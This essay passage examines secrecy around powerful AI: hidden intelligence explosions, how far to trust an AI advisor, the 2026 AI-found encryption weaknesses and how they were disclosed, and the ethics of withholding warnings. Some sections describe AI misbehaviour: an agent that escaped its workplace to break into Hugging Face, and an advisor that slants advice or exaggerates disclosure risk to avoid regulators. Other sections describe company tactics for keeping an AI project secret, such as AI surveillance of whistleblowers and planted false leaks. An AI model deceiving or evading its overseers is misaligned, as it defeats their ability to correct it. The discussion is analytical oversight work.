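A larger secret than a single AI advisor would be an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that they soon surpass people at nearly everything. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an opinion essay rather than a rigorous analysis, argues that a company might want to hide one and might succeed.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* gives some commercial motives for secrecy. A company would want to hide its AI's abilities from competitors, and it might eventually earn more by using AI to multiply its own researchers than by selling access to it. The essay says the company might also fear that officials would slow it down or nationalise it if they knew. Officials might themselves want the project kept secret for military reasons. Better security against theft would also encourage general secrecy.

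The essay acknowledges the practical objections to secrecy. The company might need customer feedback to train its models and investors' money to pay for the work. Hundreds of employees would know, the data centres would be visible from space, and foreign spies would probably find out anyway.

The essay's reply on money is fairly strong. The company could sell weaker models, or give limited access to firms that would pay a lot for it, such as quantitative traders. The essay's middle estimate for the cost of an intelligence explosion is $10 billion to $100 billion. Anthropic already spends about $10 billion on computing every quarter, so a company of that size might hide such a project in its ordinary bills. But it would still have to take machines away from paying customers, who might notice.

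The essay argues that AI workers would keep secrets better than people do. A small group of researchers could direct thousands of them. The company could record everything they did and erase their memories, and could also use AI to watch its human employees for signs of whistleblowing. But the essay assumes that AI systems can't leave their workplace, and the agent that broke into Hugging Face had left its own. AI workers may also be harder to monitor than the essay suggests when they are doing thousands of things at once.

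A whistleblower might not be believed either, since people often hear exaggerated claims about AI. One reader suggested that a company could spread false leaks beforehand so that a real one would sound like another hoax. Another reader thought a whistleblower could overcome disbelief with the AI's research outputs, logs or a large amount of internal correspondence, and the essay's author became somewhat more optimistic on this point.

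The author still thinks a secret intelligence explosion is somewhat unlikely. Companies have mostly preferred publicity so far, because it attracts staff and investors, and Anthropic chose to disclose Model 2. But the objections are much stronger against years of secrecy than against a few months, which may be all a company wants.

A company that could keep its AI's abilities secret would still have to decide whether it should. *AI Behind Closed Doors* warns that companies have weaker incentives to make a system safe when only their own staff use it, and may discover its dangers by encountering them. It also warns that power could build up without anyone outside the company detecting it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that most current rules take effect only when a company releases a system. Apollo Research, which produced *AI Behind Closed Doors*, proposes that companies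 describe their internal systems to selected staff and government agencies, and suggests that governments could offer energy and better security in return.

### Advice that nobody has tested

A decrypted message may be out of date, but someone on the other side wrote it. An AI's output, like a facial recognition match, can be wrong even when no one is trying to deceive.

Aspen Digital describes the results of Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations a powerful model called Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. A scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects produced 23,019 possible flaws, of which people had confirmed 1,587 as serious by late May 2026. Some of the others were real but minor, and some may still have been waiting for a check. People had to sort through them, and Aspen Digital notes that many defenders lack the experience to judge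 what a model tells them. Benchmark scores aren't enough to show whether a model is reliable. In November Epoch AI tried six models on its own everyday work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, including the two that ranked highest on its benchmark index.

Unreliability does not automatically favour withholding. If an advisor is right only half the time and its mistakes do no harm, the expected gain from acting today halves, but so does the value of protecting the advisor for later, so the comparison is unchanged. The balance changes when mistakes do harm, which can range from an afternoon wasted on an unnecessary software repair to a catastrophic pre-emptive attack on a country that was planning nothing.

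Overseers can check some outputs in private. They can test a flaw on an isolated computer, or write down a forecast and wait to see whether it comes true. Not acting on the forecast can even make this test more reliable, because acting may change what happens. But they can't test advice about what to do without following it. If an advisor recommends a negotiating strategy and the overseers never try it, nobody will know whether it would have worked.

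An overseer who protects the secret by acting only when the stakes are very high may ignore the AI's small recommendations for years. The first plan it tries will then be one where failure would do the most harm. The people who used Bletchley's decrypts had learned from hundreds of ordinary convoys how far to trust them. An overseer needs similar experience with the AI's advice, so it should sometimes act on modest, reversible advice even when the gain alone wouldn't justify the risk of exposure.

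An AI advisor can also slant its advice. *AI Behind Closed Doors* mentions that an internal system with its own goals might mislead a company's leaders about strategy. An enemy could similarly mislead codebreakers by planting false messages, but only after discovering that its cipher was broken. An AI advisor can mislead its overseers even while its capabilities remain secret from outsiders.

The danger is greater if the overseer also asks the advisor how likely an action is to expose it, perhaps because nobody else has a good estimate of what rivals suspect. The overseer would then depend on the advisor to judge both the gain from acting and the risk. An advisor that overrates its own plan may also overrate the cover story. One that preferred to stay hidden from regulators could exaggerate the risk of every disclosure, and an overseer who followed its advice would never make the disclosures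 that could show it was wrong.

Bletchley had a milder version of this problem, since it learned about German suspicions partly through Enigma. It was at least reading what German officers had written, and prisoners and captured documents could sometimes confirm what it read. An AI's overseer would do better to ask people who know what outsiders can see to estimate the risk of exposure without first reading the advisor's estimate. A second AI might help, though it could easily share the first one's mistakes if it came from the same developer.

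### People outside the contest

By breaking Enigma, the British learned what German forces were doing and very little else. A general AI advisor might find a drug target, a weakness in a bank's software and an enemy's supply route. The wartime rule of protecting the source would then apply to outputs that have nothing to do with any enemy.

An AI advisor's range of uses gives an overseer a reason to be cautious about acting on its advice. A medical breakthrough might alert a rival's military to what the same system could do in war. More uses also mean more future gains to protect by keeping the system's abilities secret.

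How much value an AI advisor loses when it is exposed varies greatly between fields. A rival army can change its plans when it learns that someone is predicting them. A medical treatment works just as well when people know that an AI found it, so a known advisor would be almost as useful in medicine as a secret one. The advisor would lose more of its value in markets, since other traders would try to copy or anticipate it, but protecting investors' profits is a weak reason for keeping a treatment from patients.

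An overseer who counts only its own gains will also set the threshold of stakes for acting too high, because it ignores the patients who would have received the treatment and the bank's customers.

Something similar has already happened with AI restrictions that had nothing to do with secrecy. When Hugging Face tried to use leading commercial models to investigate the break-in, safeguards meant to stop attackers blocked its requests because they looked like hacking. Hugging Face had to run GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead, which worked only because the model was good enough and the Chinese company that made it had given it away.

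AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. If an overseer withholds its findings until the gap closes, defenders lose that time. Releasing everything at once doesn't work either, because maintainers can't keep up. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 of the serious flaws to software maintainers. They had fixed only 75, and several had asked Anthropic to slow down. An overseer may therefore have to delay reporting some findings only because nobody is free to fix the flaws, and it can tell the maintainers that this is the reason.

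## The encryption weaknesses that AI found in 2026

A software maintainer who has time can usually fix a flaw in days or weeks. A weakness in the mathematics behind a type of encryption takes years to deal with, because everyone who uses that encryption has to replace it. People won't start such a big job unless someone gives them a reason. In 2026, unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses of this kind, and the companies and the US government had to decide how much to tell the public.

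They have confirmed only part of what happened. The rest comes from journalists citing unnamed sources, and some of their reports conflict.

### What the companies and agencies confirmed

On 2 December the NSA and two other American agencies said in a joint statement that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. They did not name the companies or the cryptography, and judged that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The same day the NSA told the operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography.

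Post-quantum cryptography consists of encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers, which could one day break much of today's encryption. The new methods don't need a quantum computer and often run on equipment people already own. Even so, the NSA's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, a public guide from October, compares the switch to replacing every lock in a city while the city is still running.

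Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Apple, backed the call on the day it came out, according to Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, also confirmed the news. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, as saying "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". He, too, saw no immediate threat.

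On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months". The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the new post-quantum standards use different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

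### What unnamed sources reported

VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the companies had been discussing the matter privately with the Trump administration since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress in the mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it.

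This doesn't show that the companies had found the weaknesses by the summer. The early talks may have covered only how fast the models were improving. The public may have gone without a warning for five months, or for much less.

The New York Times reported that the NSA also wanted the companies to limit any further research to a small team working closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarises that article and one from The Information, a technology news site. According to The Information, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solutions could break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet".

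The reports differ on the timing of the pause. The New York Times dated the NSA's request to "recent weeks". Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, writes that Anthropic stopped in October and Google and OpenAI in November, all at the NSA's request. Wheatley also writes that the order came just before the public warning. Both statements can be true only if the NSA asked more than once. VandeHei was not sure that all three companies had complied.

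VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models without announcing it. This weakens accountability because outsiders can't check a review they don't know about.

### Revealing the capability, hiding the findings

Wartime codebreakers acted on the messages they read but hid their ability to read them. In December 2026 the companies and the government did roughly the opposite when they announced that AI models could find weaknesses in encryption but kept the details secret. This made sense because a model can still find weaknesses after its ability becomes public, whereas attackers could use leaked details against everyone who had not yet changed their encryption.

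Acting openly would have been the most dangerous of an overseer's four options here. Someone who finds an ordinary software flaw can wait for the repair before publishing, but these weaknesses will take years to repair, and publishing the details in the meantime would help attackers more than defenders.

The companies told the government but not the public, at least for a time, so officials could start protecting their own systems before anyone else knew there was a reason to hurry. Telling no one would have protected the details best, but people would have gone on using the weak encryption.

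The government also had a good cover story, because it was already urging people to prepare for quantum computers. In June President Trump had signed an executive order setting deadlines for the change. Officials could have moved those deadlines up and cited progress in quantum computing, which people already believed in. The NSA's October guide gave quantum computers as the reason to change. If VandeHei's dates are right, some officials knew by then that AI was another reason, but there is no evidence that anyone wrote the guide as a cover story.

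Nobody involved has explained why the government mentioned the AI discoveries in December. One likely reason is that quantum computers had not made people hurry. The June order gave government agencies until 2035 to finish (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). A sudden demand for speed, with no new reason, might have been hard to believe or made people suspicious.

The secret was also becoming harder to keep. Rumours that an AI had broken a major type of encryption were circulating online before the NSA issued its warning. VandeHei writes that the warning came sooner than even the companies expected. The agency may have issued it early because of the rumours, though the timing alone doesn't prove that.

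The reported pause doesn't fit any of the four options, because it meant telling the AI to stop looking for weaknesses. Britain didn't use Enigma for its own messages, so Bletchley had no reason to stop reading it. But Americans do use the encryption these models were testing, so a thief could steal any new attack the companies developed and use it against Americans.

### What the warning gave away

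The call to change encryption was meant to protect people, but it also revealed that something had happened. Edoardo Persichetti, a researcher in mathematical cryptography, told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare". If the agency issued one every month, this one would have revealed very little.

Useful advice has to reveal more than a general warning, because nobody can replace everything at once. The NSA published a list of encryption methods that operators of sensitive networks should find and remove. The list had an innocent explanation because, as Matishak and Martin point out, none of those methods was approved for such networks at the time, and the NSA did not say that anyone had weakened them.

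Experts searched the list for clues anyway. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, guessed from the list what the secret discovery affected. He may be wrong, but a hostile intelligence service can study the same list and has more people to test its guesses.

Some of those who knew more gave hints. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, we were briefed on something." *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes this along with his advice to assume that the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, two of the most common kinds of encryption on the internet. But according to Faisal, two people familiar with the findings told the Financial Times that the findings did not compromise RSA-2048, the version that protects most websites and online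 banking. Readers couldn't tell whether Prince was describing the findings or recommending caution.

The warning also affected the price of bitcoin, a digital currency whose owners protect their holdings with similar cryptography. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026) covers the fall on 3 December, the day after the warning. James Butterfill, head of research at the investment firm CoinShares, attributed much of that day's selling to the NSA's call.

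By 7 December, bitcoin had fallen about 20 percent in a week, according to *Bitcoin Has Collapsed Spectacularly as Fear Spreads of AI Cracking Its Cryptography* (Tangermann, 2026). But it had fallen more than 40 percent since early September, so the NSA's warning can explain only part of the decline.

### What partial disclosure gained and lost

The main gain was time for people to change their encryption. The extra time is valuable even if nobody can exploit the weaknesses yet, because spies and criminals can store encrypted messages now and read them once they know how.

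Suppose a clinic sends encrypted medical records that should stay private for ten years, and someone who has been storing copies learns to read them in 2030. A record from 2026 will be exposed for the last six of its ten years. If the warning makes the clinic change its encryption in 2027 instead of 2029, two more years of records will be safe. The clinic can't protect records that someone has already copied, so each month the warning is delayed can leave another month of records exposed.

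Some organisations sped up. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to take several more years to change their own systems, but now plan to finish in the first half of 2027. Cloudflare also set a 2027 target. These companies might have done the same after a private briefing. The public warning mattered more for the hospitals, banks and small firms that nobody briefed, and it is too early to know how many of them will act on it.

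Keeping the details secret also gained time, but probably not enough for everyone. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests that others could find them too. The evidence would be stronger if the companies had said they found the same weaknesses.

Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, according to Epoch AI. If the American companies had their findings by July 2026, a rival that far behind might match them in February 2027. That is before Anthropic and OpenAI are due to finish moving their systems, and years before the executive order's first big deadline, in 2030. A rival would also have to look for the weaknesses, but it now knows they exist.

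Partial disclosure left defenders without the information they needed to plan. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets America's civilian encryption standards, published one short statement on 3 December. It urged organisations to move faster but, as Soghoian notes, named no algorithms, so a bank with a thousand systems couldn't tell which to replace first. Soghoian fears that frightened organisations will rush the work and break important systems, without the years of planning that went into fixing the Y2K bug.

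Independent experts couldn't help much either. Soghoian understands that the cryptographers who know the details have had to promise secrecy and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke. The public therefore has to trust the companies and governments when they say there is no immediate threat. Whitehouse's confirmation helps a little because it came from another country, but Britain is a close ally and heard about the discovery from the NSA.

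Vague warnings may also make people less willing to listen next time. Tangermann cites Axios on the AI industry's "growing cry wolf problem". If the switch to new encryption succeeds, nothing dramatic will happen, and many people will conclude the danger was never real.

The government could reduce some of these harms by naming the affected algorithms without revealing how the attacks work. This would help attackers narrow their search, but they can already narrow it using the NSA's list and the experts' guesses. A foreign intelligence service can follow several guesses at once, while a hospital's IT staff need to know where to start. The case for officially naming the algorithms therefore gets stronger as the guesses spread.

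### Should the research stop?

The NSA is considering lasting restrictions. Wheatley, summarising a Reuters report, writes that the agency may require AI researchers to have security clearances for this work and may limit commercial models' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. It also wants to see new code-breaking discoveries first. Faisal (2026) writes in *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* that the agency has already shown the proposals to AI companies.

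The argument for stopping is that nobody can steal an attack that a company hasn't developed. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has accepted that the government should set the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, quotes Altman explaining that people designing new encryption have to look for attacks on it, and that those attacks may also work on older encryption. Mowshowitz also wants the government to decide, and thinks that halting work at the three leading companies could gain a few months to two years.

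Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, disagrees with slowing the research. She supports delaying the disclosure of dangerous findings while people prepare (Goldwasser, 2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*). But she wants researchers to keep trying to break encryption, because people trust it when capable researchers have tried and failed. She also doubts that a few companies or one country can keep mathematical discoveries to themselves.

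Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as disclosed in the essay. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the essay in their joint statement to support testing their models. If the reports of a pause are right, the companies had already largely stopped the research they were defending.

Castro (2026) takes a similar view in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, citing the Clipper Chip. The Clinton administration proposed this encryption hardware in 1993, and it would have let the government unlock people's communications with keys the government held. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist, found a serious flaw in the chip, and the government eventually gave up the plan. Under rules like those the NSA is considering, an outsider might not have been free to look for such a flaw.

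Castro also mentions the documents that Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked in 2013. They showed that the agency had secretly worked to weaken encryption, including by influencing a standard that NIST later withdrew. The NSA both protects American communications and reads foreign ones, and seeing new attacks first would help it do both. Soghoian told Reuters that outsiders never know which of these jobs is driving the agency's decisions.

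There are practical objections too. The leading AI companies employ researchers from many countries, and Wheatley reports that some could lose access to their own work. Foreign developers would carry on. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, Geller (2026) reports that industry leaders and independent experts have argued that the controls would hurt national security.

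Mowshowitz supports the government's role but thinks a pause has serious drawbacks. General progress in AI will keep making encryption easier to break, whether or not anyone works on it directly. If the leading companies stop looking for weaknesses, they won't know what is about to fail, and they may find many at once when they start again. Mowshowitz expects that if China found an attack first, China would use it quietly for spying. A lack of visible attacks would therefore not show that the pause was working.

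Much of this disagreement depends on how soon others will make the same discoveries. Wheatley cites experts who put the best Chinese models about 90 days behind, while Mowshowitz predicts a delay of about a year. Either way, a pause helps little unless people use it to change their encryption.

It also matters which encryption the researchers are studying. Defenders already know that they should abandon the older kinds, so another attack on those would mainly help them decide what to replace first. They are about to depend on the new standards for decades, so an undiscovered weakness there would do far more harm. This is a good reason to keep testing the new encryption and, if anything is restricted, to restrict attacks on the old. Altman's point that attacks can carry over makes the two hard to separate, but a ban on both would leave the world moving to encryption that researchers had stopped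 testing with the best models.

### What companies chose to publish

AI companies were much more open about other findings in 2026, mainly when few people relied on the affected system or when its users had a quick fix.

On 30 November, two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind several of the new post-quantum standards. Matishak and Martin write that the company first showed the results to the government and a group of outside cryptographers. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in some lattice methods. According to Goldwasser, the new attack would need quantum computers of "astronomical proportions". Publishing it therefore gave cryptographers time to respond without giving criminals anything they could use.

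Because of the timing, people confused the lattice research with the secret findings. Soghoian thinks even NIST's statement of 3 December, which expressed confidence in the new standards, was only about the lattice research.

Anthropic had been just as open in July, when *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for signing digital documents that was meant to resist quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for an American standard. Its designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Because nobody had deployed HAWK, publication put no users at risk, and it stopped people from adopting a weak standard.

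It also showed everyone that an AI model could find weaknesses that experts had missed. By 9 September, Pimpale (2026) was publicly warning in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that AI might break the encryption that protects messages and web browsing. The companies and the government would have gained little by hiding the general capability in December, because outsiders already had good reason to suspect it.

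In early November Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an older form of RSA with shorter keys (Digg, *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*, 2026). Announcing them was riskier than publishing the attack on HAWK, because some old equipment still uses 1024-bit keys. But experts had been telling people for years to stop using those keys, and stronger replacements were already common. Google reportedly almost halted its cryptography research the same month.

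In April, with Project Glasswing, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, but let only selected organisations use it. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards. This gave the selected organisations a head start of about two months, long enough to repair many software flaws but far too short to replace the world's encryption.

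Repairs have still been slow. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites a review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. VulnCheck could criticise Glasswing in this detail because Anthropic publishes the ledger. No such record exists for the encryption weaknesses, so outsiders can't tell how many there are or how quickly anyone is dealing with them.

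## The ethics of holding back and of deceiving

The people who first learned of the encryption weaknesses in 2026 let others keep using encryption that they themselves had reason to distrust. Whether that was right is a separate moral question from whether they could rightly have invented a story about quantum computers to explain the sudden hurry. An overseer can hold back a warning without lying, or give a full warning and lie about how it knew, so a reason that excuses one may not excuse the other.

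### Lives now and lives later

The usual defence of withholding is that keeping the secret will save more people later than acting would save today. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined rescuers driving to save five people from a rising tide. On the way they hear of one other person in danger, but the five will drown if they stop to help. Foot thought they may drive on, but may not run over someone trapped on the road in order to reach the five.

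An overseer who withholds a warning to protect a secret resembles the rescuers in Foot's example, who drive past one person to save five. But Foot's five are already in danger, and the rescuers know how to save them. The overseer may know exactly who is in danger today, but can only estimate how many people the secret will save later. Those future victims matter just as much, but the estimate usually comes from the people who run the secret source, and they have reasons to think highly of the source.

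Suppose a warning would save ten people today but raise the chance of losing the source by two percentage points. If the source would otherwise save 1,000 people, the added risk amounts to 20 expected deaths, and the overseer should stay silent. If it amounts to only a third of that, about seven deaths, the overseer should give the warning.

The figure of 1,000 can also be too high, because a secret saves people only when somebody uses it. If the overseer will learn of 1,000 people in danger but sacrifice three-quarters of them for the same reason as today's ten, the source will save only 250. Two per cent of 250 is five lives, fewer than today's ten, so again the overseer should speak. Anyone who defends silence by pointing to future rescues should have to show that they will carry out those rescues.

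A better argument for withholding does not depend on trading one person for another. Before anyone knows who will be in danger, everyone might agree to a policy of protecting the source, because it lowers each person's risk of dying. Soldiers and sailors in the same war could plausibly have accepted such a policy. The argument is weaker when the risks and benefits fall on different people. Hospital patients have no reason to agree to leave their equipment unrepaired so that an AI company can keep its lead or a foreign government can keep an advantage over its neighbour.

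### What the overseer owes the victims

Many people think that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. On that view, an overseer who leaves a flaw unfixed does less wrong than a criminal who attacks the hospital through it. But not having caused the harm is a much weaker excuse for someone whose job is to help, such as a lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown, than for a passing stranger.

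A government has that kind of duty to its citizens, and a company has it to the customers who run its software. An AI developer that happens to find a flaw in somebody else's product owes less, but it still owes something, since reporting the flaw may require very little sacrifice.

Withholding can also turn into doing harm. If an outside researcher finds the same flaw and the overseer persuades them to keep quiet, the overseer has blocked help that would otherwise have come. If a hospital asks whether its equipment is safe and the overseer says yes, the hospital may cancel a review that would have found the problem. Letting harm happen is judged less harshly than causing it, but an overseer can rely on that milder judgement only if they don't interfere with others who might prevent the harm.

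### Dirty hands

A decision may be right and still wrong somebody. Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, gave the example of a politician whose officers have captured a rebel leader. The prisoner knows, or probably knows, where bombs set to explode within a day are hidden in apartment buildings around the city. The politician believes torture is always wrong but orders it to save the people in the buildings. Walzer thought a good politician might have to do this, and would be guilty afterwards. The guilt matters because someone who feels it will not do such things lightly.

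The online article *Problem of dirty hands* credits the philosopher Martin Hollis with using Coventry as an example, although nobody actually chose to sacrifice the city. The example also differs from Walzer's, because his politician harms a prisoner, while an overseer who withholds a warning fails to prevent harm. Both break a duty if the overseer was supposed to protect the people it left in danger.

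The philosopher Kai Nielsen replied that a politician who chooses the lesser evil has done nothing wrong, and should feel regret, even anguish, but bears no guilt. For an overseer, this dispute is mostly about what it owes after deciding. The matter could end with the decision if Nielsen is right, but on Walzer's view the overseer still owes the victims something, perhaps compensation and, once the secret no longer needs protecting, an admission of what happened. Walzer's view seems better here, because an overseer that expects to explain itself to the families has a reason to check its estimates before deciding.

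Walzer admitted that he did not know how to punish politicians for necessary wrongs. He admired the assassins in an Albert Camus play, who kill for a cause and accept execution for it. But nobody executes politicians for necessary wrongs, and if the wrong is secret, nobody complains about it either.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, Walzer later extended the idea to war in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), where he appealed to "supreme emergency". He meant a danger both close and horrifying, as when Britain faced Nazi Germany almost alone, and he thought the excuse stopped applying as the danger receded. Neither the British officials who kept the police decrypts closed for decades after 1945 nor a company protecting a lead over its competitors could use it.

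### A duty to warn, with exceptions

American intelligence agencies have a written rule for part of this problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a "Duty to Warn" Endangered Persons* (2015) describes Intelligence Community Directive 191, which James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, issued in July 2015. An agency with "credible and specific information" indicating an impending attempt to kill, kidnap or seriously injure someone must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting them. The duty applies to foreigners as well as Americans, and it also covers threats to places.

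The NSA's procedures define specific, credible and impending threats fairly broadly, according to Just Security's *Duty to Warn*. A threat is specific if the information identifies or suggests a target, a period or an area. It is credible if it is "accurate in general terms", and it may be impending even if it is months away.

The agency can waive the duty on six grounds, which Techdirt's *James Clapper Says Intelligence Community Has 'Duty To Warn' Endangered People* (2015) quotes in full:

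- The victim or the victim's protectors already know about the specific threat.
- The victim is at risk only because of taking part in an insurgency or other armed conflict.
- The agency has good grounds to think that the victim traffics drugs, takes part in assassination or other violent crime, or is a terrorist or directly supports terrorists.
- Any attempt at a warning would "unduly endanger" American personnel, sources, methods or operations.
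- The information came from a foreign government, and any attempt at a warning would unduly endanger that government's personnel, sources, methods or operations.
- There is no reasonable way to warn the victim.

An agency that follows the rule has to look for a safe way to warn before it can choose silence, so Techdirt is too harsh in thinking that Clapper put the rule on paper mainly to list these exceptions. Just Security's *Did the U.S. Fail Its “Duty to Warn” Jamal Khashoggi?* points out that the source exception applies only if "any attempt" at a warning would cause undue danger, and that an agency may warn anonymously if nothing else would protect the source. If no waiver applies, the agency should resolve close cases in favour of warning. Whether it may stay silent still depends on what "unduly" means, and an agency can read that word generously.

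The agency that holds the secret also decides whether to waive the duty to warn. A records request attached to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Amended Complaint* (2019) lists the steps agencies must document, including a senior officer's review of the threat and the justification for any decision not to warn. The public knows little about how this works in practice. When the institute sued for the procedures, the CIA released its rules with much of the text blacked out, and the State Department withheld what was apparently its description of the waivers, according to the institute's *The Intelligence Agencies' "Duty to Warn"*.

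The institute brought the case because of Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist living in the United States. In October 2018 a team of assailants killed him inside the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. A week later the *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had earlier intercepted Saudi officials discussing a plan to capture him. A State Department spokesman said the United States had no advance knowledge of his disappearance. The intelligence agencies would not say whether they had any records about warning him, and the D.C. Circuit allowed this in *Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University v. CIA* (2021). According to the opinion, the agencies reasoned that confirming they had records would show they had been able to learn of the plot, and saying they had none would show a blind spot. Khashoggi's family therefore can't find out whether an agency tried to warn him,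 knew of the danger but waived the duty to warn, or never knew.

VOA's *US Invoked 'Duty to Warn' Ahead of Moscow Attacks* (2024) also points out that nobody outside the agencies can count the threats they let proceed. A newer law, the U.S. Code's *Requirements with Respect to Duty to Warn Former Senior Officials*, requires an agency that warns an American inside the United States to tell the director of the FBI, who keeps a record. It does not require a record of the people an agency decided not to warn.

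Publicly known warnings show that agencies can often protect both the victim and the source. In April 2019 police in Oslo told Iyad El-Baghdadi, a colleague of Khashoggi's, that he was in danger from the Saudi government. The CIA had passed the information to the police through Norway's security service. But an agency can meet its duty to warn without saving anyone. In March 2024 the United States warned Russia of a coming attack by extremists, and its embassy in Moscow publicly told Americans to avoid large gatherings, including concerts. President Putin dismissed such warnings as provocation, and two weeks after the embassy's warning gunmen killed more than 130 people at a concert hall on the edge of the city.

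The directive would be a useful starting point for AI overseers, but it has two large gaps. It binds only intelligence agencies, and it covers only harm that somebody intends. emptywheel's *How Does Duty to Warn Extend to Cyberattacks?* (2015) asked whether an agency would have to warn a company about a serious hack, and noted that the NSA had secretly counted threats to property as threats of bodily harm for another purpose. Even if the duty did extend to hacks, it would cover only attacks that someone was planning. An AI advisor might instead find a flaw in hospital equipment or a dangerous side effect in a common drug, either of which could kill people without anyone intending harm. A rule for AI would therefore have to be based on the danger to the victim, whether or not anyone intended it.

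### EncroChat and ANOM

Police forces have had to apply a similar duty to hundreds of threats within months. In the spring of 2020, French police broke into EncroChat, a company that sold encrypted phones to about 60,000 people, many of them criminals. For about ten weeks they copied users' messages and shared them with other countries. Some messages contained plans to kidnap or kill, and the police could keep reading them only while users trusted their phones.

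European human rights law gives the police little room to stay silent about a threat to someone's life. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state can violate the right to life if its authorities knew, or ought to have known, of "a real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life and did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. British police have since developed a standard notice, often called an Osman warning, in which an officer tells someone that their life is in danger and that the police will not say how they know.

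This made a good disguise because officers had been giving the same notice for years based on tips from informants. A drug dealer who received one in May 2020 could suspect that one of his own associates, or a rival's, had talked to the police. In July, Britain's National Crime Agency said police had dealt with more than 200 threats to life. The warnings do not seem to have given the operation away. EncroChat found the police software after customers complained that a function for wiping their phones had stopped working.

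Dutch police protected a gang's intended victims while they still needed to keep their access to EncroChat messages secret. The messages led them to shipping containers that the gang had fitted out as a prison, one with a dentist's chair for torture. Police warned the victims, who went into hiding, and watched the site. They did not arrest the suspects until 22 June, more than a week after EncroChat had told its users to throw their phones away.

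In the ANOM operation, the FBI secretly ran the phone service itself. Police collected about 27 million messages from some 12,000 phones before ending the operation in June 2021 with more than 800 arrests. The FBI reported acting on more than 100 threats to life, and Australian police reported acting on 20 threats to kill. The FBI did not collect messages from phones in the United States, but Australian police agreed to watch those phones for threats to life. The FBI usually received copies of the messages three times a week, so it might not have read a threat sent on a Friday evening until Monday. If someone had died in between, the police could hardly have called themselves bystanders, because they had supplied the phones that criminals were using to make these plans.

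These totals come from agencies that wanted the operations to look good. They don't show how many of the plots would have ended in murder, how officers disguised most of the interventions, or how many threats they read too late. Even so, the police acted on far more threats than a strict rule to protect the source would have allowed, and both secrets lasted long enough to produce hundreds of arrests. The comparison with Bletchley favours the police in one respect, because they wanted to keep reading for months, while Bletchley needed to keep reading for years.

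### Silence, misleading acts and lies

When the police give an Osman warning, they withhold information openly, since the person who gets it knows that they have a source and won't name it. The British, by contrast, staged the reconnaissance flights in the Mediterranean so that the enemy would draw a false conclusion. A plain lie goes further. In northern Iraq in 1995, Rick Francona and a heavily armed CIA team went to tell an American missionary that Iran's Revolutionary Guards planned to kill him. They introduced themselves with the words "We're from the State Department," and the missionary, who could see their rifles, asked whether they had anything more specific.

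In *Lying* (1978), the philosopher Sissela Bok argued that there is a presumption against every lie, so anyone who tells one needs a justification. She argued in *Secrets* (1982) that keeping a secret needs no justification in itself, since people have many innocent reasons for privacy. But she was much more suspicious of secrecy among those with power over others, as an AI overseer has.

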